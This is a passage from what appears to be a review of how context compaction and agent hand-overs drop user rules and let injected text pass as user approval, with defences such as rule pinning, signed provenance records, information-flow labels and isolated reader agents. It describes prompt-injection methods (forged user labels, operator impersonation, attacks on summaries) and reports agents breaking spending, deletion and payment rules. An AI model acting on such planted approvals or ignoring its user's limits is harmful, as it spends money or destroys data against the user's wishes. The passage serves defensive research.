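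Chen's experiment tests that link. In each episode, a single agent received a rule, worked through a long series of harmless steps and then got a request that would break the rule. The agent had to answer with one tool call, and a program checked the call for the forbidden effect. Five of the nine tasks concerned company policies that a model could not guess, such as a ban on purchases above $100 or on email to outsiders. The other four concerned actions that models often refuse to take anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number. Seven models attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

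No model broke the rule while it was in full view. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. They took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes when no rule had been stated, so compaction removed more than half of the rule's effect. Violation rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. The increase averaged 50 percentage points for company policies and 6 for actions that models tend to refuse anyway. It was 43 points for the purchase limit, which is close to the user's $500 rule.

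Chen then had a separate model judge whether each summary still contained the rule, using 405 episodes from five of the seven models. Some of these episodes included an attack on the summary. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 episodes where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. Three judges from different model families gave nearly the same split on a smaller sample, although one labelled every rule as dropped, so its labels were uninformative. Chen got more direct evidence by editing the summaries by hand. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes when he removed it from a summary, and in none when he put it back.

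When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. Teams that compact hard and often to save tokens therefore run the greatest risk of having their instructions lost or violated.

Keeping a rule in context after compaction may not always be enough to make an agent follow it. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent had to suggest emails for deletion but wait for the user's approval before deleting any. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, and deleted emails in 30 of 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30 sessions, the summary left out the rule. When the next user message repeated the rule, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The summary was the same whether or not the rule was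 repeated, and it may have continued to point the agent towards deletion.

### When one agent summarises for another

Chen had three models write summaries for one another to find out whether the summariser or the agent caused the policy violations. In this table, rows show the model that wrote the summary and columns show the model that acted on it. Each figure is the share of 15 episodes in which the agent broke a company policy.

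| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 had seemed immune to the problem in the main test. Here it broke the rule in only 7% of episodes with its own summaries, but in 53% with DeepSeek's. Chen's conclusion that the violations follow the summariser and not the agent is a little too strong, because with DeepSeek's summaries the rate still varied from 33% to 93% depending on the agent. Averaged over the table, changing the summariser moves the rate by up to 51 points, and changing the agent moves it by up to 26.

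These were single-agent sessions in which one model took over from another, and they are the closest available evidence on hand-overs within a team. An orchestrator that briefs the buyer after a long price comparison is also summarising. If the briefing leaves out the user's spending limit, the buyer cannot know about it, so a more careful buyer helps only if it would have asked about a $2,000 order anyway. Giving the summarising to the cheapest model in the team would therefore be a false economy. Testing each agent separately could also miss the problem, since GLM-5.1 and its summaries both looked safe until GLM-5.1 had to rely on another model's summary.

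### Pinning the rules

Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The program copies the rules into a separate store that the summariser cannot change. After each compaction, it puts them back into the context word for word and checks that they are present. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

With pinning, no model broke a rule in the main test. Chen also attacked the summaries, either by crowding the rule out with bulky text or by planting text meant to make the summariser omit it. Neither attack raised the average violation rate above the 30% that ordinary compaction caused, but both could make models that had otherwise performed well break rules. When Chen chose the most effective of several planted texts for each of three models, violation rates rose to between 65% and 100%. With pinning, the rate stayed at 0% under the two standard attacks,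 but Chen does not report testing pinning against the texts selected for each model.

Chen also tested whether pinning obstructed permitted work, such as a purchase below the limit or an email to a colleague, and found no sign that it did. Across three models and 84 attempts, agents with pinned rules completed 99% of these actions, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule in their ordinary history. However, each attempt was a single action, so the test did not cover long jobs. Putting the rule in the system prompt worked just as well against compaction, because programs usually protect that text, but only the operator can write there, and the $500 rule came from a user. Warning agents to treat outside material as untrusted left violations at 43%, because the summary had already deleted the rule.

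Pinning failed against text that impersonated the operator and claimed to replace the pinned rules. When this text was too recent to have been summarised, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Adding a note that nothing in the conversation could override the pinned rules reduced violations to 10%, but with 60 episodes per condition, the improvement could be due to chance. The model receives both the real rule and the false replacement as text, and Chen concludes that real rule changes must reach the program through a separate channel that outsiders cannot write to.

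The method also works only for rules that are stated explicitly, so it would catch "ask before spending over $500" but not a preference that the user only implied. In a team, the program would have to pin the rule for every agent that can spend money, because pinning it for the orchestrator would not help if the buyer never received it. Pinning keeps rules from being lost but does not remove errors, so the false supplier approval could remain in the summary next to the pinned rule.

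### Losing track of who spoke

A summary can also keep a statement but attribute it to the wrong source. Agent programs normally store each message with a role, which records whether it came from the user, the model or a tool. Just before compaction, some programs replace these roles with written labels and combine the messages into one text for the summariser. If a web page contains text that imitates the label for a user's message, the summariser cannot reliably distinguish that text from a real user message.

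*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested nine coding agents for this weakness. Dabirsiaghi works at the security vendor Pixee, but has published the code and data. The test planted a false approval in material the agent read, and a model judged whether the summary recorded it as the user's instruction. Each agent had 15 trials, five with each of three models. In the five agents that flatten the history (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands), the summary attributed the false approval to the user in 87% to 100% of trials. This never happened in the four that keep typed roles (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue). The trials used each agent's real summarising prompt but an artificial conversation. A larger test of pi with a wider range of texts gave a lower rate, 67% to 69% for each of three model families.

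The imitation label accounted for most of the effect. In one comparison on pi, hostile text passed as the user's in 87% of trials with the label and 6% without it. Telling the summariser to ignore instructions in the history was much less effective. When Dabirsiaghi added Gemini CLI's version of this rule to a flattened history, the rate fell from 53% to 46% with an Anthropic model and from 83% to 62% with an OpenAI model. Further compaction did not remove the false approval, which was still present after five rounds in every chain where the first summary had included it.

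Once a false approval was in the summary, agents treated it like a genuine one. With a history of about 26,000 tokens, they carried out the approved action in all five runs, whether the approval was false or genuine. With about 263,000 tokens, they did so in two of five runs in each case. In a live test of pi, the agent first inspected the outside material and refused to do what it recommended. After compaction, it went ahead in three of six sessions. In the matching sessions without the false approval, it never did so after compaction, although it did once beforehand. The summary could keep the agent's findings but reverse its conclusion. In scripted tests with a detailed refusal in the history, the agent carried out the action in only 1 of 50 runs, so a summary should preserve an agent's objections as well as the user's rules.

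False permissions survive compaction well, although real prohibitions often vanish. Part of the difference arises because the two studies used different prompts and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. Another likely reason, which follows from what Salle and colleagues suggest, is that a permission helps the agent with its next step, whereas a prohibition only restricts what it can do.

Dabirsiaghi's simplest fix is to alter any imitation labels before flattening the text, so they no longer look real. Another is to keep the typed roles. Neither discards any of the conversation, so they should do little harm to a team's performance, although Dabirsiaghi did not measure task success. For programs that continue to flatten, he tested a check that compares every statement attributed to the user in the summary with the user's messages, which the program still has. If a statement resembles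 the outside material more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote, the check relabels its author as unknown.

At the recommended setting, the check caught 77% of the false attributions and relabelled 2% of legitimate statements. A stricter setting caught 82% but relabelled 9%. Requiring an exact match relabelled at least 72% of the legitimate content, because summaries paraphrase. The legitimate statements came from only four sessions, and none of the attacks were designed to evade the check, so results in real use could be worse. Even a 2% error rate would matter if a relabelled statement were the user's spending limit.

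### Permissions drawn from a summary

Some defences limit what an agent can do, even when it has been misled. In Progent, a model uses the user's request to write a policy listing the permitted tools and the values they may receive. A separate program then blocks any call the policy doesn't permit. This works only if the text Progent treats as the request comes from the user. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, and every one put the summary in the position of a user message, where such a defence looks for the request. In their tests with a small summarising model, attacks on an agent with Progent succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases, compared with 33 of 100 without any defence.

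In one experiment, which resembles the purchasing example, a user told the agent the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The attacker had written the notice, which gave a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Policies based on the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or in 59% when a newer model wrote the policy. Policies based on the user's own words never allowed that payment.

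Fei and colleagues propose a fix that separates what the agent reads from what the policy depends on. Their gate attaches a cryptographic tag to every user message on arrival. At compaction, the program copies these messages unchanged, while the agent keeps working from the summary. Before anyone writes a new policy, the gate checks that the user's messages are genuine, complete and in order. If they are not, it permits no actions. An attacker can therefore stop the agent from working but cannot change its permissions. The check takes less than half a millisecond per request.

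They tested the gate on 40 replayed single-agent sessions that contained attacks:

| What the agent read | Source of the policy | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no compaction | User's request | 2 | 27 |
| Summary in the user's position | Summary | 7 | 9 |
| Summary as a tool result | Latest message only | 0 | 18 |
| Summary in the user's position | Gate | 0 | 13 |
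| Summary as a tool result | Gate | 0 | 19 |
| User's messages only | Gate | 1 | 26 |

The gate itself does not appear to reduce task success. With the summary presented as a tool result, the agent completed 19 tasks with the gate and 18 without it. The drop from 27 tasks to 19 comes with the summary, since an agent that read only the user's messages completed 26. The agent and the summariser were both GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, so the loss might be smaller with newer models. All the sessions contained attacks, so these figures measure task success under attack, not in ordinary work.

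Moving the summary out of the user's position stopped as many attacks in this test as the gate did, but it also hid the user's earlier messages from the component that wrote the policy. In the rent experiment, policies based only on the latest message never restricted the recipient, so they would have allowed a payment to anyone. Writing one policy at the start and never changing it avoids the summary, but an agent with such a policy completed the user's second task in 7 of 60 harmless sessions, compared with 41 of 60 when each request got a new policy.

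Fei and colleagues list teams of agents among the settings they have not yet measured. The same confusion can arise there without compaction. When Claude Code starts a helper agent, the helper receives the main agent's instructions as a user message. If the buyer worked this way, a policy based on its "user" would depend on the orchestrator's account of what the user wanted, including any supplier that the orchestrator wrongly believed to be approved. The gate would have to carry the user's original messages to the buyer, and even then it could protect only what the user specified. If the user had asked for an order from "whichever supplier is approved", the supplier's name would still have to come from a document, and the gate cannot tell a genuine document from a forged one unless the document's source is authenticated too.

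## Recording where each remembered statement came from

To judge whether a supplier's name in a document is genuine, a system has to know where the document came from and keep that information attached through every note, summary and hand-over.

### Naming the sender

The simplest form of provenance is a tag on each message that names its sender, as Lee and Tiwari proposed in *Prompt Infection*. The tag helps an agent distinguish another agent's message from the user's, so text from a web page is less likely to be mistaken for a new order from the user. But it names only the latest sender. When the false supplier approval reaches the buyer, it is correctly tagged "orchestrator", with no record that it came from a web page.

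A tag is also only text in the context window. A model may ignore it, and an outsider may forge it, as with the speaker labels in Dabirsiaghi's compaction tests. Later designs therefore use ordinary software to write and read tags. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that wraps each retrieved entry in markers with its identifier and trust level. A program reads these markers before a payment or another sensitive action, so it doesn't depend on the model's account of which memories the model used.

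### What a useful record holds

A record that follows the supplier claim through the team would need at least these fields:

| Field | Entry for the false supplier approval |
|---|---|
| Source | The web page's address and a fingerprint of its text |
| Author | The researcher, which wrote the note |
| Time | When the researcher opened the page and when it saved the note |
| Inputs | The page, two price lists and the user's request |
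| Transformations | A summary by the researcher, then a shorter version by the orchestrator |
| Verification status | Unchecked |

Source and author need separate fields because an honest agent can record a claim from a dishonest source. The list of inputs matters most for summaries, which have one author but many sources. The verification status lets the whole team rely on a check made after the statement was recorded. For example, if the user confirms that the supplier is approved, the record can show this, and the buyer need not ask again.

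Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage system stores most of this. Each entry holds its text, its writer, the time, fingerprints of the original data and of the writer's prompt, a trust level, and a list of parent entries with a number for how strongly each one influenced the new text. MemLineage has no field that shows whether anyone has checked the claim.

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. A complete log would show that the supplier page influenced the order, but the page is not evidence that anyone approved the supplier. They also treat the origin of a record as worth recording. A link that software logged when an agent opened a page deserves more confidence than one that a model inferred afterwards.

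### What a signature proves

An attacker who can edit memory records can make a hostile entry look trustworthy, so MemLineage requires a cryptographic signature on each record. Each user, agent or tool that may write to memory has a private key and a public key, and the system keeps the public keys in a register. The writer signs the whole record with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that exact record. If someone changes even one character of the text or raises the trust level, the check fails and the system drops the entry.

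MemLineage also adds a fingerprint of each entry to a log that only grows. Deleting an entry adds a new line to the log and leaves the old one in place, so nobody can remove an entry without leaving a trace.

A valid signature proves who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the entry is true. If the researcher believes the web page and saves "supplier approved", the signature on that note is valid even if the page is wrong.

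Ouyang and Hou tested signatures alone against three scripted attacks on a single agent's memory. In the first, an outsider with no registered key tried to plant an entry, and the signature check stopped it. In the second, a hostile entry arrived by a permitted route, such as a tool result, and the agent signed it. In the third, the agent read hostile material and signed its own summary of it. Signatures did not stop the second or third attack. The study excludes attackers who have stolen a private key or taken over the computer, against whom signatures would also fail.

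Even this limited protection seems to be uncommon. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident records in the work they reviewed.

### Labels that follow information

Information-flow control is an older method from computer security that gives data labels and updates them whenever a program combines the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system called Fides. In the simplest case there are two labels, trusted and untrusted. If a result depends on n inputs with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, its label is

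ℓ(result) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ,

where ⊔ picks the less trusted of two labels. The result is trusted only if every input is. A policy then refuses sensitive actions that depend on untrusted data. An order to the falsely approved supplier would fail this test, because one of its inputs was a public web page. The policy needs no opinion on whether the page is true.

A more detailed label can list everyone who could have written the text, and a summary's label then combines the lists from all its inputs. For confidential material, a label lists who may read it, and a summary may go only to people on every input's list. If A, B and C may read one note and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. The same rule could determine which agents in a team receive a summary.

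The method is less precise for language models than for ordinary programs, where one can usually trace which values went into a calculation. A model may draw on anything in its context window, and the surrounding software cannot detect which parts it used. Fides therefore gives a model's answer the combined label of everything the model read.

### When too much becomes untrusted

This caution leaves few summaries trusted in a team that summarises often. Suppose that each message independently has a 5% chance of being untrusted. A summary of 20 messages then stays trusted with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the orchestrator combines three such summaries into one briefing, that probability falls to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Agents could therefore rarely use a briefing to justify a sensitive action, even though 95% of messages are trusted.

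In practice, untrusted messages are concentrated in a few conversations. In the purchasing team, almost all would come from the researcher, so summaries of other conversations would usually stay trusted. But any briefing that mentions web prices would be untrusted, and the buyer needs prices for every order.

Labelling each claim separately avoids most of this loss. If each claim in a summary comes from one message and carries only that message's label, 95% of the claims stay trusted. The claim about the spending limit keeps the user's label, and the claim about the supplier's approval keeps the web page's label.

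Paraphrase makes such labels hard to maintain. A model may write that "the approved supplier offers the chairs for $480, which is within the limit". That sentence combines a claim from the hostile page, a figure from a price list and a rule from the user, but its wording doesn't show which part came from which source. Costa and colleagues mention a remedy from Siddiqui and colleagues, in which the system looks for the messages that influenced an answer and generates the answer again from those alone. The new answer can carry a more trusted label, but the system has to do the extra analysis and generate the answer twice.

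### Keeping untrusted text away from the agent

Fides avoids some over-labelling by hiding untrusted text from the agent. When a tool returns data with a less trusted label than the current context, Fides stores the data under a name and shows the agent only the name. The agent can pass the name to another tool, and Fides fills in the content. For example, an agent can forward three emails without reading them, so a hostile instruction in one cannot change what the agent does next.

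If the task needs the stored untrusted content, the agent can send a question about it to an isolated model that has no tools. The answer is saved in another named store and is also labeled untrusted. The agent can also read stored content directly, but its whole context then becomes untrusted, and the policy will block later sensitive actions. Parts of an action can be labeled separately, so a policy can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the body.

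Costa and colleagues also describe policies that accept very short answers. If the isolated model can return only "yes" or "no", an attacker cannot pass an instruction through it, so a policy may let the agent act on the answer. This restriction protects better against prompt injection than against false facts. In the purchasing example, the attacker only needs the model to answer "yes" when asked whether the supplier is approved. The tested version of Fides did not use this feature.

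Costa and colleagues ran a single agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. They repeated each test five times with GPT-4o. The percentages below are averages that weight the four kinds of software equally. The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues concluded AgentDojo had misclassified.

| System | Successful attacks | User's tasks completed, no attack | User's tasks completed, under attack |
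|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 41.9% | 39.2% |
| Fides without label checks | 21 | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| Fides with label checks | 0 | 50.0% | 50.2% |

Costa and colleagues report that Fides completes 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent, meaning the second row's ordinary agent under the same checks. But its success rate on benign tasks is about 34 points lower than an unprotected agent's. Nearly 24 of those points are lost before the policy refuses anything, because GPT-4o had trouble working with named stores. It confused the names or made unnecessary calls that lowered the trust of its context.

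A better model reduces this part of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, Fides completed 68% of travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. Both models are old, so current ones may well lose less. But some of the loss comes from the policy itself. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. A purchasing team that receives its shopping list from an outside customer would have the same problem.

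AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks use. The perfect security result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but real operators don't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Fides can also pass on false content without breaking its rules. For example, a hostile email might get the isolated model to write an empty summary, which the agent would then deliver.

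### Carrying labels through stored memory

Ouyang and Hou argue that Fides leaves a gap between sessions, because its labels last only as long as a run. If the researcher saves a summary on Monday, the buyer may retrieve it on Friday without any sign that it came from the web. MemLineage stores the label in the signed entry and works out the label of each new entry c from its parents p:

trust(c) = max over p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p).

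Trust levels run from 0 for trusted material to 3 for external material, so a higher number means less trust. The weight w(p, c), between 0 and 1, estimates how much the parent influenced the new entry. The bracket equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a summary draws on the user's rule and the supplier page, with τ = 0.3. The summary counts as external if the page has a weight of 0.8, but as trusted if the page has a weight of 0.2, because pages below the threshold don't affect the result.

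The simplest method is to give a weight of 1 to every entry the agent had in front of it. This never loses a label, but it brings back the over-labelling described above. The alternative is to have a second model score each parent, but this can lose labels over several steps. Ouyang and Hou calculated that if the scores started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewriting, the score would be about 0.22 by the fifth rewriting. That is below a threshold of 0.3, so the hostile material would count as trusted. At the same rate, the last of the nine hand-overs in a chain of ten agents would score about 0.05. A threshold that looks safe after one summary may therefore be far too high for a long chain.

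Another weakness of MemLineage is that, by default, it treats an entry with no parent above the threshold as trusted, so a missing record has the same effect as a good one. In Ouyang and Hou's checks, hostile text got through when the agent saved a note without listing its source. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rest on entries without parents. By Ouyang and Hou's analysis, it would also block an email the user had requested in a saved reminder.

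The program that checks actions examines each parameter separately, such as the recipient and the amount of a payment. A trusted bill may authorise a recipient, but a note from outside may only be in the context and may not authorise anything. In 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a rule that labelled the context as a whole allowed none. The rule that checked each parameter blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and still let nine of the actions go ahead, some after replacing the attacker's values with ones from a trusted source.

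MemLineage's main results come from scripts with fixed outcomes and no live model. The full system stopped all three attacks described earlier and allowed all four harmless workflows. These tests confirm that the rules work as Ouyang and Hou intended, but don't measure how often they would fail in use.

The tests with live models were small. In one test, an agent summarised a hostile document in one session and retrieved the summary in the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex and no defence, the agent carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials. With MemLineage it never did, though that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to 16%. With GPT-5.2, the agent never carried out the action, even without a defence.

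In another test, Ouyang and Hou set up an agent to trust instructions in tool results and gave it six combinations of a banking task and an attack. All six attacks succeeded both with no defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded with MemLineage. The agent completed the user's task in two of the six cases with no defence, two when MemLineage only refused the hostile payment, and four when MemLineage replaced the attacker's values with those from a trusted bill. The last figure is optimistic because the trusted bill came from the benchmark's own answers. A real system would need an authenticated source, such as the bank's invoice records.

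Signing and saving an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds. These delays are negligible compared with a model call. They don't include the time taken by the second model that scores the parents, which adds a call for every entry the agent writes.

All of these tests concern one agent's memory. The design also covers messages from other agents, which it classes as external if they come from a machine the operator doesn't control. But the log sits on a single machine, and Ouyang and Hou did not test a version shared by several machines, which a team spread over two companies would need.

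### Tracing the path afterwards

Fides and MemLineage must decide whether to allow an action before it happens. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines the log of a run after it has finished. NeuroTaint reports which untrusted source influenced which sensitive action but blocks nothing, so it has no direct effect on benign task success, and the paper does not measure any.

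The operator first lists the tools that can bring in untrusted text and the tools that can do harm. NeuroTaint builds a graph of how material moved between them, and saves this graph with the agent's memory so that it survives the end of a session. When the log shows a sensitive action, NeuroTaint compares the action's content with every source that could have reached it. It starts with an exact match for a unique marker that it attached to the source text. Next it looks for partial copies, using

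σ = |LCS(s, a)| / min(|s|, |a|),

where s is the source, a is the content of the action, and LCS is the longest sequence of characters that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps. A value of 0.15 is enough for an alert in most cases. After that it compares meanings, first with the whole source and then with parts of it, to catch paraphrases.

Sometimes a source changes what an agent does even though none of the source's wording appears in the action. If all the text comparisons find no match, NeuroTaint replaces the source with a neutral phrase, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the same action. NeuroTaint treats a "no" as evidence that the source influenced the agent, but this answer is the model's prediction and can be wrong.

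Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios for 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, an untrusted source influenced a sensitive action. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. It missed seven of the 42 cases in which the text had been rewritten several times, a weakness it shares with MemLineage's fading scores.

NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 harmless scenarios where the action merely shared a topic with an untrusted source, but in only two of the other 186. Nearly every note in the purchasing team is about suppliers and prices, so this weakness could produce many false alarms there. A second model can remove some of them. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flagged cases and judged whether each action was unsafe, it dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also eight of the 187 real cases.

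Cai and colleagues also ran a version of Fides on the same scenarios. It found 108 of the 200 real cases and wrongly flagged 106 of the harmless ones. These results are weak evidence of how well Fides protects an agent, since Costa and colleagues designed it to restrict what an agent reads and does, not to search logs. The tested version also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, so it may not have worked properly there. On two existing benchmarks of unsafe actions, the two systems did about equally well.

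The audit ran after the agent had finished its work and added an average of 0.25 seconds for each unit of the run. Only some actions needed a prediction of what the agent would have done, and each prediction used an average of 457 tokens.

NeuroTaint is the only one of the three systems with results from multi-agent frameworks. Cai and colleagues class seven of their 20 frameworks as multi-agent. In those seven, NeuroTaint found 66 of 70 real cases and raised nine false alarms in 70 harmless ones. In the other 13, it found 121 of 130 and raised seven false alarms in 130. Detection was about equally good in both groups, and the higher false-alarm rate in the multi-agent group could be due to chance. However, all the frameworks used scenarios from a common set of templates, so a scenario in a multi-agent framework did not necessarily involve several agents. The closest test of a hand-over between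 agents is a group of 30 cases in which material crossed from one session or one agent to another. NeuroTaint found 28 of them, but the results don't separate crossings between sessions from crossings between agents.

Because NeuroTaint works on finished runs, it would detect the supplier page's influence only after the buyer had placed the order. Its graph would still show which later notes came from that page, and anyone deleting the false approval needs that information.

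## Separating sessions and agents

Separation limits where the false supplier approval can spread. Each user, task or agent has its own memory, and the system controls what passes between these memories. This can contain a false entry that nobody has recognised as false, but it also holds back true entries. In some tests, dividing the work among agents that each saw little of it also made a team more likely to carry out harmful requests.

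### Where to draw the boundary

According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, multi-agent frameworks currently either share all memory or give each agent a store that no other agent can read. Fully shared memory leaks private information, but agents with separate stores cannot pass on what they have learned. Most of the designs below share only part of the memory, which can be divided by user, task, agent or the trustworthiness of the material.

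Separating memory by user keeps one person's memories out of another person's work. Lin and colleagues describe MemLeak, an experiment with synthetic users in which memories leaked because a search over a shared pool returned other users' entries. A system could block such leaks by giving each user a separate store, filtering entries by their recorded owner, or checking who owns the search results. *AIM* (2026), a memory framework for several users and agents, builds the restriction into the search index, so the model never has to decide whether to reveal a private entry. The restriction covers only entries the system has classified as private.

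Separating sessions by task gives each job a fresh history. A false approval from last month's chair order cannot affect this month's laptop order, but the team may have to ask for the delivery address again. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a compromise in which a saved workspace keeps task settings, tool configurations and finished work, but no transcripts, reasoning or tool logs. Colleagues who open the workspace can continue from the settings without reading the old conversation. This approach would remove the supplier page, but not a false approval that someone had already saved as a setting.

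Separating agents keeps what one agent reads away from the others. In the default set-up of *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a single model call chose the actions of every robot in a team from a prompt containing all their observations. Malicious text in one robot's observations also affected another robot in three of five runs, and in all five runs of an earlier test. Using a separate model call for each robot stopped this spread, even though the robots still shared a task list and memory. Separate calls did not protect a robot from malicious text in its own observations.

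Separate agents can also check one another if their answers are independent. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a method in which several agents answer the same question and the answer most consistent with the others is selected. Three researcher agents might all repeat the same false approval if they share a notes file, or if they keep separate notes but have all read the same web page.

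Separation by trust level depends on where a statement came from, regardless of which agent handled it. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) gives each stored claim the authority of the context it came from. The agent's own conclusions inherit that authority, much as new entries inherit trust levels in MemLineage.

Any of these boundaries can conflict with what users want from the memory. *GateMem* (2026) uses 91 long episodes and 2,218 hidden checks to test agents that serve several people from one memory. The checks measure whether an agent helps the people entitled to an answer, withholds information from everyone else and forgets what it must delete. These three goals were consistently in tension across the systems and models tested.

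### A worker that reads and reports

Another way to protect a team of agents is to separate planning from reading. The planning agent starts a worker agent with a fresh context, which reads a web page and returns a short answer in a fixed format. The program then discards the worker's context. The planning agent never sees the page itself.

*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed version of this design. The paper proposes it because an ordinary agent rereads a hostile instruction at every later step. In tasks with four tool calls, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded in 60.5% of cases when the instruction first appeared in the first tool result, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and none in the fourth. The tasks in these groups may have differed in other ways, so rereading might not explain the whole difference.

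In AgentSys, the main agent sends each tool call in the form

call(t, x, I),

where t is the tool, x its arguments and I the format of the answer the agent expects. For the supplier page, I might ask for a product name, a price and a delivery time. The main agent has to choose this format before anyone opens the page, so the page cannot influence which information it requests.

The worker then receives only

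(y, I, S),

where y is the raw tool output and S is a compact list of the tool calls so far. It gets neither the user's request nor the main agent's history. The worker extracts the requested values and returns them as JSON, a standard text format for structured data. The program adds this short object to the main agent's history and keeps the raw page out.

The check on the returned object is fairly weak. Wen and colleagues write in their overview that the program rejects answers in the wrong format, but in their detailed description it requires only valid JSON and treats the requested format as a "best-effort" contract. An answer with an extra field could therefore pass. A text field can also contain an instruction, such as a sentence added to a supplier's name.

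A worker may need more tools to finish its job. If it tries to use one that can change something, such as a payment tool, a second model (the validator) decides whether the call fits the user's request. The validator sees the request, the list of calls and the proposed call, but no raw tool output. If it rejects the call, a third model (the sanitiser) removes any instruction-like text from the tool output, and the worker starts again. After a limited number of attempts, the worker reports an error.

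Short answers can carry false facts in AgentSys, as they can in Fides. If the main agent asks for a field called "approved", the worker will correctly report the value on the supplier page, "true". The validator doesn't check the main agent's own calls, and AgentSys, unlike Fides, doesn't label the value as coming from an untrusted page, so the order can go ahead. If the main agent asks only for the product, price and delivery time, there is no field for the approval, and the worker probably won't pass it on.

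### What the isolation costs

Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys mainly with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used to test Fides. AgentDojo's tasks are for a single agent, which AgentSys splits into a main agent and temporary workers. The test therefore covers hand-overs between them, but not a team whose members keep memories of their own. Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributed:

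| System | Attack success | User's tasks completed, no attack | User's tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% | 48.27% |
| Isolated workers only | 2.19% | 56.10% | 52.61% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 8.62% | 62.49% | 50.19% |
| Isolated workers and validator | 1.54% | 57.66% | 52.53% |
| Isolated workers, every output sanitised | 0.18% | 50.85% | 53.16% |
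| Full AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% | 52.87% |

Isolation alone reduced attack success by 28.5 points and benign task success by 7.4. The full system reduced attack success further without measurably reducing benign task success. Its benign result differed from that of no defence by less than one of the benchmark's 97 tasks, though Wen and colleagues call this a slight improvement.

The paper doesn't fully explain why adding the validator and sanitiser to isolated workers raised benign success by about eight points. It says these components help the system recover from contaminated tool outputs, but the benign tests contained no attacks. Variation between runs may account for some of the gain. The low result for sanitising everything is easier to understand, because a model that deletes instructions from every document will also delete some that the task needs.

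In the same comparison, IsolateGPT, which separates applications more strictly by putting each in its own sandbox, stopped every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks (6.25%).

AgentSys used 3.25 million tokens on the benchmark, about four times the undefended agent's 0.82 million, to complete roughly the same amount of work.

The design may suit long tasks better than short ones. The paper gives success figures of 44.46% on short tasks and 19.08% on long ones for the undefended agent, and 39.78% and 24.58% for AgentSys. Each pair adds up to the system's overall success rate, so the figures are shares of all tasks, not success rates within each group. They therefore don't support the paper's claim that performance fell by 57% on long tasks without a defence. For every 100 tasks, AgentSys completed about five fewer short ones and five more long ones than the undefended agent, as one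 would expect if a shorter history helps mainly when the full history would be long.

Attackers who knew how the system worked succeeded slightly more often. The success rate rose from 0.78% to 1.43% with a handwritten attack on the returned object, and to 2.06% when another model repeatedly refined the attack. In the banking tasks, which most resemble purchasing, it rose from 2.78% to 6.94%. All of these attacks planted instructions, so the figures are weak evidence about plain false statements like the supplier approval.

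Wen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not know what format to request when it is exploring. A researcher told to "find anything that might affect this purchase" cannot list the relevant fields in advance. If the format is too narrow, the worker may drop a warning that the product is unsafe, but a free-text field for "other information" would let hostile text back in.

### Access rules for shared records

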